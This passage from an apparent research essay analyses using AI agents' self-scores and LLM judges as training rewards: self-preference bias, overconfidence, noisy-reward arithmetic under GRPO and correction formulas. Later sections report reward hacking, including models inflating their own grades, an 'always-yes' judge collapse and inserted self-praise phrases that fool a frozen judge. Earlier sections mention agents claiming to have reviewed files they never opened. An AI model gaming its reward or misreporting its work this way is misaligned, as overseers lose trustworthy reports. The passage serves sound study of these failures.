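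Both judges preferred GPT's patches, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. GPT solved 35 per cent of the full set of 100 tasks and Gemini 22 per cent, so GPT's patches probably deserved some of their higher marks. Averaging the two judges' self-preference cancels out differences in patch quality, because both judges rated work by the same two models. The average is (23 − 19) / 2, or only 2 points. Most of GPT's apparent self-preference could therefore be a preference, shared by Gemini, for patches that were better or looked better.

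Both judges were overconfident about both sets of patches. Even the lowest average estimate, GPT's 51 per cent for Gemini's patches, was more than twice Gemini's success rate on the full set. Self-preference therefore can't be the main reason for the overconfidence in this study.

### How large self-preference is

Larger studies of self-preference mostly use written answers and short programs, not agent runs. They need an independent measure of quality, which they get in different ways.

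*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses gold judgements from a panel of three other models to measure how much a judge favours its own answers. The judge and the panel each choose between the judge's answer and another model's. The bias is the share of contests the judge awards to itself minus the share the panel awards to it. Qwen2.5-72B awarded itself 52.3 per cent of its contests with Llama-3.1-70B and the panel awarded it 54.5 per cent, so Qwen slightly underrated itself. Llama awarded Qwen only 50.0 per cent, so a comparison between the two models' ratings alone would have suggested self-preference. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 answers.

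By this measure, small models were much more biased than large ones. The gap was 41.7 points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. But a judge that can't tell good answers from bad would also show a large gap. If a model deserved to win 8 per cent of its contests but picked each winner at random, it would award itself 50 per cent and appear to have a bias of 42 points.

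Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used matched comparators to remove this effect:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer.
2. Find another model whose answer was also worse than that reference.
3. Measure how likely the judge is to vote for its own answer over the reference, and how likely it is to vote for the other model's answer.
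4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

A judge that guesses will vote for both bad answers equally often, so the difference between its votes for the two will be about zero. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave 35.5 per cent of its vote to its own wrong answers, but the difference was only 0.3 points. Qwen2.5-72B gave 62.0 per cent of its vote to its own wrong answers and the difference was 19.3 points, so a substantial bias remained.

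Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier studies and concluded that, on average, poor judging accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference. About half of the results lost statistical significance. Models differed widely, and some judges voted for their own bad answers less often than for other models' bad answers.

Roytburg and colleagues also found more self-preference in larger models, whereas Chen and colleagues found less. On MMLU, the difference rose from 2.8 points for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to 19.3 for the one with 72 billion, though the estimate for the larger model is based on only 50 questions. The two results can both be true because Chen and colleagues averaged over all contests, including those the judge deserved to win, while Roytburg and colleagues looked only at contests it should have lost. A large model can judge most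 contests fairly and still prefer its own answer in the few where that answer is worse.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used regression on independent human scores. In simplified form, the model is:

judge's score = judge's leniency + b × human score + self-bias, if the work is the judge's own + family bias, if it comes from a related model + error

The human score serves as the measure of quality, and b reflects how strongly each judge's ratings respond to it. Self-bias is the extra credit a judge gives its own work after adjusting for quality and leniency. Nine models each answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators rated every answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B rated its own unusually harshly. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured models from their own families.

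The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most answers scored between 0.9 and 1, so they could still change a ranking. The human scores weren't very reliable. Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.28, though the annotators often gave identical scores because most answers were good. If the annotators missed real differences in quality that a judge detected, the regression could count deserved marks as self-bias.

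Running tests can provide a firmer standard for checking a judge's ratings. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. For each judge, they calculated how often it wrongly passed its own failures and divided that by how often it wrongly passed the failures of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. It was 0.8 for Qwen 235B, but the margin of error included 1.

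A judge that wrongly passes 0.5 per cent of other models' failures and 10 per cent of its own has a ratio of 20, so GPT-5 could have reached that ratio without accepting most of its own bad code. Its verdicts were right 97 per cent of the time overall. Its own failures might also have been harder to spot, because a strong programmer mostly fails on difficult problems. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared programs that were about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio fell, but it was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. It was zero in the easiest group.

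On medical advice, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of about 4 points out of 100 compared with a panel of other models. On simple instructions that a program could check, such as avoiding commas, its ratio was 1.5, with a margin of error that included 1. Self-preference therefore depends heavily on the task, the model and the measure, and results for short programs may not hold for agents. In the iPhone study described earlier, which used agent runs, a GPT judge passed slightly fewer GPT runs than a Gemini judge did.

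### Why agents might overrate their work

Overconfidence doesn't depend on an agent's commitment to its own approach, which is one proposed cause. The agents that gave the estimates for Kaddour and colleagues hadn't written the patches, and they were just as overconfident about tasks that nobody had started. Commitment might still make the problem worse when an agent rates its own run, because after an hour on one approach it may defend that approach instead of looking for reasons to give it up.

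A patch can also look right without working. This would explain why agents ranked the tasks no better after seeing the patches, and why searching for bugs helped in some cases. It doesn't explain why the estimates were high, because they were already high before there was a patch. For Gemini and Claude, the average estimate fell once the agent had seen a patch.

Models may also favour their own text because they recognise it. Pombal and colleagues found that judges better at recognising their own output also showed more self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, Llama-3.1-8B's bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But both results would also fit a preference for a certain style, whoever wrote the text, and the bias towards related models suggests the same. Neither explanation accounts for overconfidence about another model's patches.

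Sometimes an agent misjudges its work because its information is out of date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one practitioner's experience with an agent that resumed an interrupted job and reported that the work was done, because the working directory was clean and nearly everything on the task list was ticked off. Both came from the same failed attempt, and the code didn't contain the finished work. A second call to the same model would probably make the same mistake if it saw only the task list.

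None of these explains why Gemini gave an average estimate of 99 per cent before it had started. Kaddour and colleagues describe this as a reluctance to express uncertainty, but that description does not explain the cause.

People misjudge their own work too. In *Measuring Student Self-Assessment against Viva-Demonstrated Mastery in a Large First-Year Programming Course* (2026), students reported which of 60 tasks they had mastered, and oral exams checked their claims. All 208 overestimates were on the last nine tasks, at the hard end of the course, where the average rate of overestimation was 17.6 per cent. Agents may likewise rate themselves more accurately on easier work than SWE-bench Pro, where none of the three models solved more than 35 per cent of the tasks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who supervised a coding agent were about equally confident whether or not they had caught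 a hidden defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one defect and missed another rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught the defect. Asking agents how thoroughly they checked may be less useful, because many claimed to have reviewed files they had never opened.

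## Which rating errors distort learning and which average out

An agent that overrates all its runs by the same amount may learn exactly what it would from accurate scores. But a much smaller error can ruin the training if the agent can cause it.

Rating errors come in four kinds. Random noise, such as a slip of the mouse, is unrelated to the run. A constant shift adds the same amount to every score. A task-dependent shift is the same for every attempt at one task but differs between tasks, perhaps because a rater is stricter about code than about emails. A feature-linked error depends on something the agent can include in a run, such as a confident closing message.

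How a rating error affects learning depends on the learning rule. GRPO compares runs within a group. Filtering keeps only the runs that score above a threshold and trains the agent to imitate them. A scaling rule, like the one in ruvector-sona, multiplies each update by the score.

| Error | Comparison within a group | Keeping runs above a threshold | Scaling the update by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
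| Random noise | Averages out over many groups, but slows learning | Moves borderline runs in and out of the training set | Averages out over many runs |
| Constant shift | Cancels | Changes how many runs survive, sometimes to all or none | Makes every update larger or smaller |
| Task-dependent shift | Cancels if each group contains only one task | Fills the training set with leniently scored tasks | Gives leniently scored tasks larger updates |
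| Feature-linked error | Makes the feature more common | Keeps runs that have the feature | Gives runs with the feature larger updates |

### The ten runs under each rule

The runs in the ten-run table all attempt the same task, so they can form one GRPO group. Their average self-score is 0.86 and the standard deviation is 0.073. GRPO turns the self-scores into these pushes:

| Self-score | Successful runs | Failed runs | Push |
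|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 4 | +1.22 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 5, 6 | +0.54 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 7 | −0.14 |
| 0.80 | – | 8, 9 | −0.82 |
| 0.70 | – | 10 | −2.18 |

Run 4 failed but gets the same push as run 1, the highest-scoring success. Run 3 succeeded, but training makes it slightly less likely. If the hidden tests had supplied the reward, each success would have received a push of +1.53 and each failure −0.65.

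Subtracting 0.56 from every self-score, which removed the agent's overconfidence earlier, changes nothing in this table because the average also falls by 0.56. But a filter with a threshold of 0.8 keeps nine runs before the subtraction, six of them failures, and none after it, because the highest score is then 0.39. A developer who recalibrates scores therefore also has to reset the threshold.

Under the scaling rule, the subtraction cuts the multiplier for run 1 from 0.95 to 0.39 and for run 10 from 0.70 to 0.14. The sum of the ten multipliers falls by about two-thirds, but the failures' share of it falls only from 69 to 66 per cent, so the agent mostly learns less from nearly the same mixture of good and bad runs.

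Suppose the agent also attempts a documentation task ten times, with the same pattern of scores but each 0.15 lower. GRPO gives these runs the same advantages as the bug-fix runs, as long as it compares them only with each other. The filter keeps nine of the bug-fix runs but only two of the documentation runs, so the agent trains far more on fixing bugs just because it is less confident about documentation.

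Leniency cancels out in GRPO only if it raises every score in a group by the same amount. If human A had scored runs 1 to 5 and a much stricter colleague had scored runs 6 to 10, runs 1 to 5 would have gained an advantage unrelated to their quality. Giving each group to a single rater avoids this. Leniency can still be uneven with a single rater because scores can't go above 1. A rater who adds 0.2 to most runs has to add less to the best ones, which then stand out less.

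Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the effect of a rater using only the middle of the scale. But it magnifies small differences when scores bunch together, as self-scores often do. In the table above, a 0.05 difference between two self-scores becomes a 0.68 difference in the push. If all ten scores had been within 0.01 of each other and differed only by noise, GRPO would have scaled that noise up to the same spread as real differences in quality.

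### Yes-or-no rewards with fixed error rates

The effect of random errors is easiest to calculate when a rater only accepts or rejects runs, so that the reward is 1 or 0. Suppose the rater accepts 80 per cent of successful runs (the true-positive rate) and 10 per cent of failed runs (the false-positive rate), whatever else those runs contain. Youden's J is the difference between the two rates, here 0.7. If 30 per cent of the attempts succeed, the comparison within a large group goes like this:

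1. A successful run earns 0.8 on average and a failed run earns 0.1.
2. The average reward in the group is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.
3. Subtracting this average leaves +0.49 for a success and −0.21 for a failure.
4. A perfect rater would have produced +0.70 and −0.30, so each push is 0.7 times its proper size.

The same subtraction works for any success rate p:

average push on a success = J × (1 − p)

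average push on a failure = −J × p

Rating errors multiply the whole learning signal by J, which is 1 for a perfect rater. The false-positive rate has no separate effect at this stage because it raises the average reward of successes and failures by the same amount. When J is 0, successes and failures earn the same average reward, so the agent learns nothing about succeeding. When J is negative, training favours failures, which could happen if a rater likes long, reassuring reports and the agent writes them mainly when something has gone wrong.

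*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for GRPO and tests it by corrupting the rewards of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, as it learned to write Python. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

In the ten-run table, a pass mark of 0.5 gives a J of 0.71 for human A's scores and 0.10 for human B's. Accepting self-scores of 0.8 or more gives a J of 0.14, because all three successes pass but so do six of the seven failures. Subtracting 0.56 from the self-scores leaves no run passing, so J falls to 0.

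GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a complication. Errors change how much the rewards vary, so the full multiplier is:

J × (standard deviation of the outcomes / standard deviation of the rewards)

In the example above, the multiplier is 0.69, almost the same as J. If only 1 per cent of attempts succeed, the same error rates give a multiplier of 0.23, because false positives then make up most of the rewards. A rater who never accepts a failure but misses 30 per cent of successes also has a J of 0.7, but the multiplier at the same success rate is 0.84. For an agent that rarely succeeds, false positives are therefore much more harmful than false negatives. Rad and colleagues' experiments also suggest this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that, at a J of 0.3, their model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false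 positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

It is less clear whether noise also lowers an agent's final accuracy. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that, as long as J is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change the final accuracy. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that noise does lower it when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, as it often does, because a weaker reward signal balances the penalty sooner. The two results don't conflict, since Rad and colleagues' theory leaves out the penalty. In practice, most training also stops long before the theoretical end point.

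### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows both error rates, simple arithmetic removes the bias:

corrected reward = (reward − false-positive rate) / J

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, and El Mansouri and colleagues both use this formula. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, J is 0.7. A reward of 1 becomes 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.286, and a reward of 0 becomes −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.143. The averages then come out right:

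- successful runs: 0.8 × 1.286 + 0.2 × (−0.143) = 1
- failed runs: 0.1 × 1.286 + 0.9 × (−0.143) = 0

The reward for any single run is still wrong, and only the average over many runs is correct. For example, a failure that the rater accepted now gets a reward of 1.286 instead of 1.

Standard GRPO cancels this correction, because shifting and rescaling all the rewards in a group doesn't change the model's updates. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after dividing by the standard deviation, while El Mansouri and colleagues divide instead by an estimate of how much the true outcomes vary.

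El Mansouri and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With this variant, if all tasks share one pair of error rates, the correction only multiplies every push by 1/J. A developer could get the same update by raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model. The correction may still help, but it adds no information about which runs succeeded.

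El Mansouri and colleagues tested the method on grade-school maths problems, flipping correct verdicts at the rates in the example. Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.33 per cent accuracy with clean rewards, 69.40 with noisy ones and 71.17 with the correction. For Llama-3.2-1B the figures were 65.69, 59.84 and 71.04. The Llama result is odd, because a correction that only restores the clean signal shouldn't beat clean rewards by five points. They suggest that the correction may also act as regularisation, which helps the model generalise.

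With real reward models in place of artificial noise, accuracy rose by 2.3 to 6.7 points under Dr. GRPO. Another of their comparisons suggests caution about the smaller gains. They added the correction to standard GRPO but kept the usual division, which cancels the correction out and makes the two updates algebraically identical. Accuracy should have stayed the same, but with one reward model it fell from 76.47 to 72.82 per cent. This 3.65-point drop more likely shows how much results vary between training runs, though they read it as proof that the division needs adjusting too.

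Cai and colleagues also offer a version that needs only the false-negative rate. If that rate is 0.2, accepted runs get a weight of +0.2 and rejected runs get −0.8. Successful runs then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Failed runs average −0.7 if the verifier accepts 10% of them, so the agent learns by moving away from failures. To estimate the false-negative rate, they send a random sample of rejected answers to a second verifier during training.

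### How many runs to check

Estimating the error rates requires runs whose outcomes the developer has established independently of the rater. The developer counts how many of the failures the rater accepted and how many of the successes it rejected. With m checked successes and m checked failures, the usual 95 per cent margin of error for J is about:

1.96 × √((FPR × (1 − FPR) + FNR × (1 − FNR)) / m)

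FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. El Mansouri and colleagues give a stricter formula, which guarantees the precision whatever the true rates are. To be 95 per cent sure that the estimate of J is within a fraction δ of its true value, m must be at least 2 × ln(80) / (δ² × J²). The table shows the minimum m from each formula for an estimate within 10 per cent of the true value.

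| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Checked runs of each outcome, usual formula | Checked runs of each outcome, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 196 | 1,789 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1,009 | 5,478 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | about 19,000 | about 88,000 |

A fairly good rater needs about 400 checked runs in all, while a nearly useless one needs tens of thousands. Halving J quadruples the guaranteed number. The total is also larger when one outcome is rare. If an agent succeeds on 5 per cent of its runs, finding 196 successes requires checking about 3,900 runs.

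The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any estimation error. If the estimate of J is 0.05 too low and the true value is 0.7, the correction multiplies by 1.54 instead of 1.43, which hardly matters. If the true value is 0.1, it multiplies by 20 instead of 10. Even with perfect estimates, the correction in the last row of the table changes a reward of 1 to 6 and a reward of 0 to −4, so each update would be extremely noisy.

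El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of their training problems, which gave them 747 correct and 747 incorrect answers. Their formula bounds the error in J at 0.108, or 18 to 23 per cent of its value for their two reward models. The usual formula gives a margin of about 0.04. But they made the incorrect answers by altering numbers in correct ones. A rater might spot these more or less easily than an agent's own mistakes, and neither formula accounts for that.

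### Errors an agent can learn to trigger

The correction treats all failed runs alike. Suppose a rater accepts 5 per cent of ordinary failures but 60 per cent of failures in which the agent's closing message claims that every test passed. If the agent makes this claim in one failure in eleven, the overall false-positive rate is 10 per cent, as in the example. After the correction, a failed run with the claim receives an average reward of 0.71, and one without it receives −0.07. The agent can therefore gain almost 0.8 by adding the claim to a failed run. As it learns to do so, the false-positive rate rises towards 60 per cent and J falls from 0.7 towards 0.2.

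Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and judges and concluded that whether a model can learn to exploit errors matters more than how often they occur. One of their main examples is an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, in which a model learned arithmetic tasks from a checker that had been set up to accept wrong answers if they contained a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent when the checker was accurate. When the trigger was the word "Certainly" at the start of the answer, accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because the model gained too little by using it. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the model already produced it.

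Accidental faults can have the same result. One language-model judge tended to accept answers that opened with stock phrases about reasoning. After a model was trained on this judge's ratings, 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".

Other persistent faults do little harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. These gaps raised the reward during training by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.20 points. The share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 training steps, which suggests that the model never learned to exploit the gaps.

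### The dispute over noisy rewards

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much rating error training can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the fraction of tests passed, with a small penalty for leaving out the code block. In the main experiment, they flipped every test result for a group of 16 attempts with a fixed probability, making a new random draw each time the problem came up.

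The model's average score on 90 validation problems was 0.890 with clean rewards. It stayed within 1 point of that with rewards flipped in up to 20 per cent of groups, and within about 2 points at 30 per cent. The 95 per cent interval at 20 per cent noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the real loss could be larger than the measured one. The model's best score was 8.3 points below the clean one at 40 per cent noise and 30.1 points below at 50 per cent.

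Flipping all the ratings in a group is a mild form of noise. It reverses the update from every attempt in the group, so the average update is (1 − 2p) times the clean one, where p is now the share of groups flipped. With 20 per cent of groups flipped, 60 per cent of the signal remains, and the ranking within each group is either entirely right or entirely reversed. When Plesner and colleagues flipped attempts or single tests independently, a rate of 10 per cent lowered the best score by 3.6 to 4.6 points. They also left the penalty for missing code unchanged, so some of the improvement at high noise rates may come from learning the right format.

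Zhu and Kang (2026) wrote *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* in response to earlier claims that a model could learn nearly as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones. One of the earlier studies used wrong answers produced by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zhu and Kang rechecked these answers with stronger models, a symbolic checker and manual inspection, and found that 16.4 per cent were correct. They removed the correct answers, which left 12,769 maths problems, and trained the same model again.

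When every reference answer was wrong, accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with clean data, depending on the benchmark. The loss rose steadily from 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the answers were wrong to 9.8 when all of them were. Five modified algorithms trained with half the answers wrong ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO on clean data. One of the five was Cai and colleagues' correction, which did not help even though it was given the true error rates.

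Zhu and Kang then checked 600 examples from a data set for turning questions into database queries and found that people had made errors in 372 of them. Across five larger models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi's explanation is that the two papers studied different kinds of noise. The errors Plesner and colleagues studied were random and changed every time, so they could average out. A wrong reference answer stays the same each time the problem comes up. Because these wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes, the model could reproduce them easily, and it earned 149 per cent more reward on the wrong data than on the clean data.

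The headline noise rates are not comparable either. Flipping half of all groups leaves a J of 0 on every problem, while making half the reference answers wrong leaves the other half of the problems with perfect rewards. This is why 50 per cent noise was far more damaging in the paper that flipped groups.

Comparisons within a single study give the best support for the explanation. In Egashira and colleagues' study, random errors mostly delayed learning, while errors that the model could trigger stopped or reversed it on the same kind of task. Plesner and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the tests with language-model judges. The model's best score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters. With a judge of 4 billion it was 0.704, well below the 0.880 that the model reached with 30 per cent of groups flipped. The model trained with the smaller judge peaked early and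 then got worse, while that judge's ratings of it kept rising. But each judge had only one training run, and the two judges differed in how often they erred as well as in the kinds of errors they made.

Another study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate left a model worse than it started. A judge that was 81 per cent accurate on both successes and failures would have a J of 0.62, and random errors at that level should only have slowed learning.

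The harm from noisy rewards depends on the training set-up and the model as well as the kind of noise. In tests by El Mansouri and colleagues, random flips at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 lowered Qwen3-4B's score by nearly 13 points. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of such losses to the training set-up, which had a fixed budget and lacked a commonly used limit on the size of updates. When El Mansouri and colleagues restored that limit in a short test, the score with noisy rewards rose by about 6 points. In another study, Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 4 points when the rewards for 40 per cent of questions were flipped, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent.

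### From yes-or-no verdicts to graded scores

Nearly all of this research uses yes-or-no rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues converted their reward models' continuous scores into yes-or-no verdicts before correcting them, and left richer rewards to future work. The closest thing to a quality score is the fraction of tests passed in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, but each fraction combines only three exact test results.

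Part of the theory extends to graded scores. Under GRPO, the correlation between scores and outcomes within a group replaces the multiplier. It equals the gap between the average push on successes and the average push on failures, divided by the gap that a perfect score would produce. For the ten runs, the correlation is 0.74 for human A, 0.36 for the self-scores and 0.19 for human B. The agent would therefore learn about a third as much from its own scores as from the hidden tests, even though it overrates itself by 0.56.

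The correlation describes only that average gap. Graded scores also rank the failed runs against each other, and the agent learns from this ranking whether or not it is sensible. GRPO makes run 4's actions more likely and run 10's less likely, although both runs failed. This is useful if run 4 scored higher because it was closer to a fix, but if it scored higher only because its summary was more confident, the agent learns to write confident summaries.

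A lenient human rater and a uniformly overconfident agent both shift every score by a constant amount. This affects filters and scaling rules but not GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score. Much of an agent's preference for its own work may cancel in the same way, since it produced every run in the group. Halo effects and the overrating of plausible-looking code depend on features of the run, so a correction that assumes fixed error rates doesn't remove them.

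Random noise in human scores is a bigger problem than the experiments suggest, because it takes many runs to average out. Plesner and colleagues used 768 runs per training step for about 260 steps, or roughly 200,000 scores. A person who rates 300 runs provides less than half the scores needed for one step. If the developer reuses those 300 scores in several rounds of training, a careless 0.9 on a failed run is repeated in every round and acts like a wrong reference answer.

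How these rating errors affect training on long agent runs is still unknown. None of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model examined how errors in verifying agents' work affect training. Most of their tasks were mathematical, and 44 of the studies used a Qwen model.

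## What happens when an agent is trained on its own scores

The most damaging rating errors are the ones an agent can learn to trigger. When an agent's own score is its reward, it can increase the reward just by writing a higher number. Developers can make this harder by moving the scoring to a separate call or to a frozen copy of the model, but either way the agent can still find some way to get more reward without doing better work.

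### Why always answering 1 is optimal

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent's reward is the score that it writes at the end of the run.
2. The agent can write 1 after any run, however bad the work was.
3. Honest scores would average less than 1, because the agent sometimes fails.
4. Training moves the agent towards whatever earns the highest average reward.

If the first three premises hold, an agent that gives itself a 1 after every run gets more reward than an agent that scores itself honestly. A run that does nothing and ends with a 1 gets as much reward as a perfect run. The fourth premise adds that training will produce an agent that always gives itself a 1.

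Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that inflating its own scores is an agent's optimal strategy even when a task has many steps and each step has its own reward. Suppose honest work gets an average reward of at most r per step, where r is less than 1. An agent that inflates every score gets 1 at each step. If it works honestly for one step instead, it loses at least 1 − r on average, and it can't make up the loss later because no step's reward is more than 1.

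The fourth premise is the least secure. A policy-gradient method can reinforce only the scores that an agent actually produces, and a penalty for moving away from the original model also limits how far the agent changes. But self-scores usually start high, and GRPO can strongly reinforce the higher ones even when they differ only slightly. Suppose an agent writes 0.9 after half of its runs and 1.0 after the other half, regardless of quality. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so GRPO gives the runs scored 1.0 an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training also has far more chances to reinforce a high score than the actions that fix a particular bug, because the agent writes a score on every task and those actions may never come up again. Once every run scores 1.0, the agent stops learning, even if its work is poor.

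| Who gives the score | Which premise fails | How reward can still rise without better work |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, within the run | None | The agent writes 1 |
| A separate call to the same model, which training keeps changing | Premise 2, because the judge can refuse to give a 1 | The work becomes more persuasive, or the judge becomes more lenient |
| A frozen copy of the model | Premises 1 and 2, because a model that training can't change gives the score | The work becomes more persuasive |

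### A score written in the run itself

Africa and Ting tested the argument on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. In the first condition, the model answered, then graded its answer, and the grade was its reward. In the second, it received the same instructions and also graded itself, but an external check supplied the reward. In the third, the external check supplied the reward and the model gave no grade.

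When Llama was rewarded with its own grades for its summaries, the grades climbed to about 0.95, but measured quality stayed around 0.05. Measured quality was about 0.20 with the external reward. The average grade exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when the grade had no effect. On film reviews, the excess was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and close to zero or negative when it was not.

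The 0.92 figure exaggerates the inflation. The external check for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference, and even a good summary rarely scores close to 1. ROUGE's low scores affect both conditions, so the difference between them, about 0.37, is a better estimate of how much inflation the reward added.

Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades too, but still got 75 per cent of the answers right. This is consistent with the argument that the reward will stop depending on the work, which can happen without the work getting worse. Each training run lasted only 500 rounds, and larger models may behave differently.

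### A separate call to the same model

If a separate call gives the score, the agent can't simply give itself a 1. But the judge shares the agent's parameters, so every update to the agent also changes the judge. An update that makes a certain kind of answer more likely might also make the judge more likely to approve of it. If the developer trains the judge's verdicts on the same reward, training directly favors leniency, because a yes gets a higher reward than a no.

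*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was trained to follow detailed instructions and judged its own responses. Each request came with a checklist, such as three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", and the reward was the fraction of items that the model considered met. Its reward rose, but within 400 steps its score on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent.

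Dash and colleagues call this failure "always-yes collapse". The judge approves nearly every item in every answer, so the scores no longer show which answers are better. Checklist rewards from a separate judge raised IFEval scores by up to 11.1 points, so the checklist itself wasn't the problem. To stabilise the shared model, they kept training the judge on examples with known labels from outside the model, so it no longer relied only on its own judgments. They also replayed earlier examples and penalised it for saying yes too readily.

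### A frozen copy

Freezing the judge prevents it from becoming more lenient, but the agent can still learn what it scores highly. The Qwen team encountered this problem in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trained a model to predict how a computer would respond to an agent's actions. A language-model judge graded the predictions on five criteria. The model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its grades without making the predictions more accurate. In response, the team had a program check some of the predictions and showed the judge only the prediction, without the accompanying reasoning.

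Self-praise is easy to spot and remove. An answer can also persuade a judge because its mistake looks like sound work. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies how training makes such answers more common.

Qwen3-4B answered school maths problems from the GSM8K collection four times each, then judged its own answers without access to the correct ones. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model on these pairs to prefer the accepted answers, using direct preference optimization (DPO). After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new problems. A program compared each final answer with the correct number. Neither the agent nor the judge had access to these numbers, and they were not used in training.

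Averaged over three repeats, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72 per cent before training to 94 per cent after it, while the share that were correct went from 21 to 20 per cent. In a longer experiment with five rounds, the pass rate stayed around 90 per cent and accuracy hardly changed.

The judge becoming more lenient could have produced part of this rise, so Zhou also had a frozen copy of the original judge score wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, it accepted 65 per cent of the earlier wrong answers and 89 per cent of the later ones. For an 8-billion-parameter model, acceptance rose from 44 to 93 per cent. The wrong answers themselves had therefore become more convincing. The accepted ones from after training were shorter on average than those from before, and were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

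As a control, Zhou repeated the training with the same problems and method but chose the preferred response in each pair by checking it against the correct answer. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the model's accuracy changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. In the matching run with self-judged pairs, the pass rate rose by 0.14 while accuracy stayed flat. This suggests that the self-judged reward, rather than DPO, caused the gap to widen.

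When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both agent and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five repeats and didn't rise in the other two.

### How large the gap can get

The gap between pass rate and accuracy follows from the judge's two error rates. If a is the share of answers that are correct, then:

pass rate = a × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − a) × false-positive rate

Subtracting a from both sides gives:

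gap = (1 − a) × false-positive rate − a × false-negative rate

Before training, 20.9 per cent of the answers were correct. The judge accepted 65.1 per cent of the wrong answers and rejected 3.6 per cent of the right ones. The gap between the share of answers it accepted and the share that were correct was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51.

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything. The false-positive rate is then 1 and the false-negative rate is 0, so the gap is 1 − a. No experiment could break this bound, because a pass rate can't exceed 1, though Zhou calls the bound falsifiable. An experiment can show how close training comes to it.

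| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school maths, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, school maths, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, school maths, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, questions about common misconceptions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

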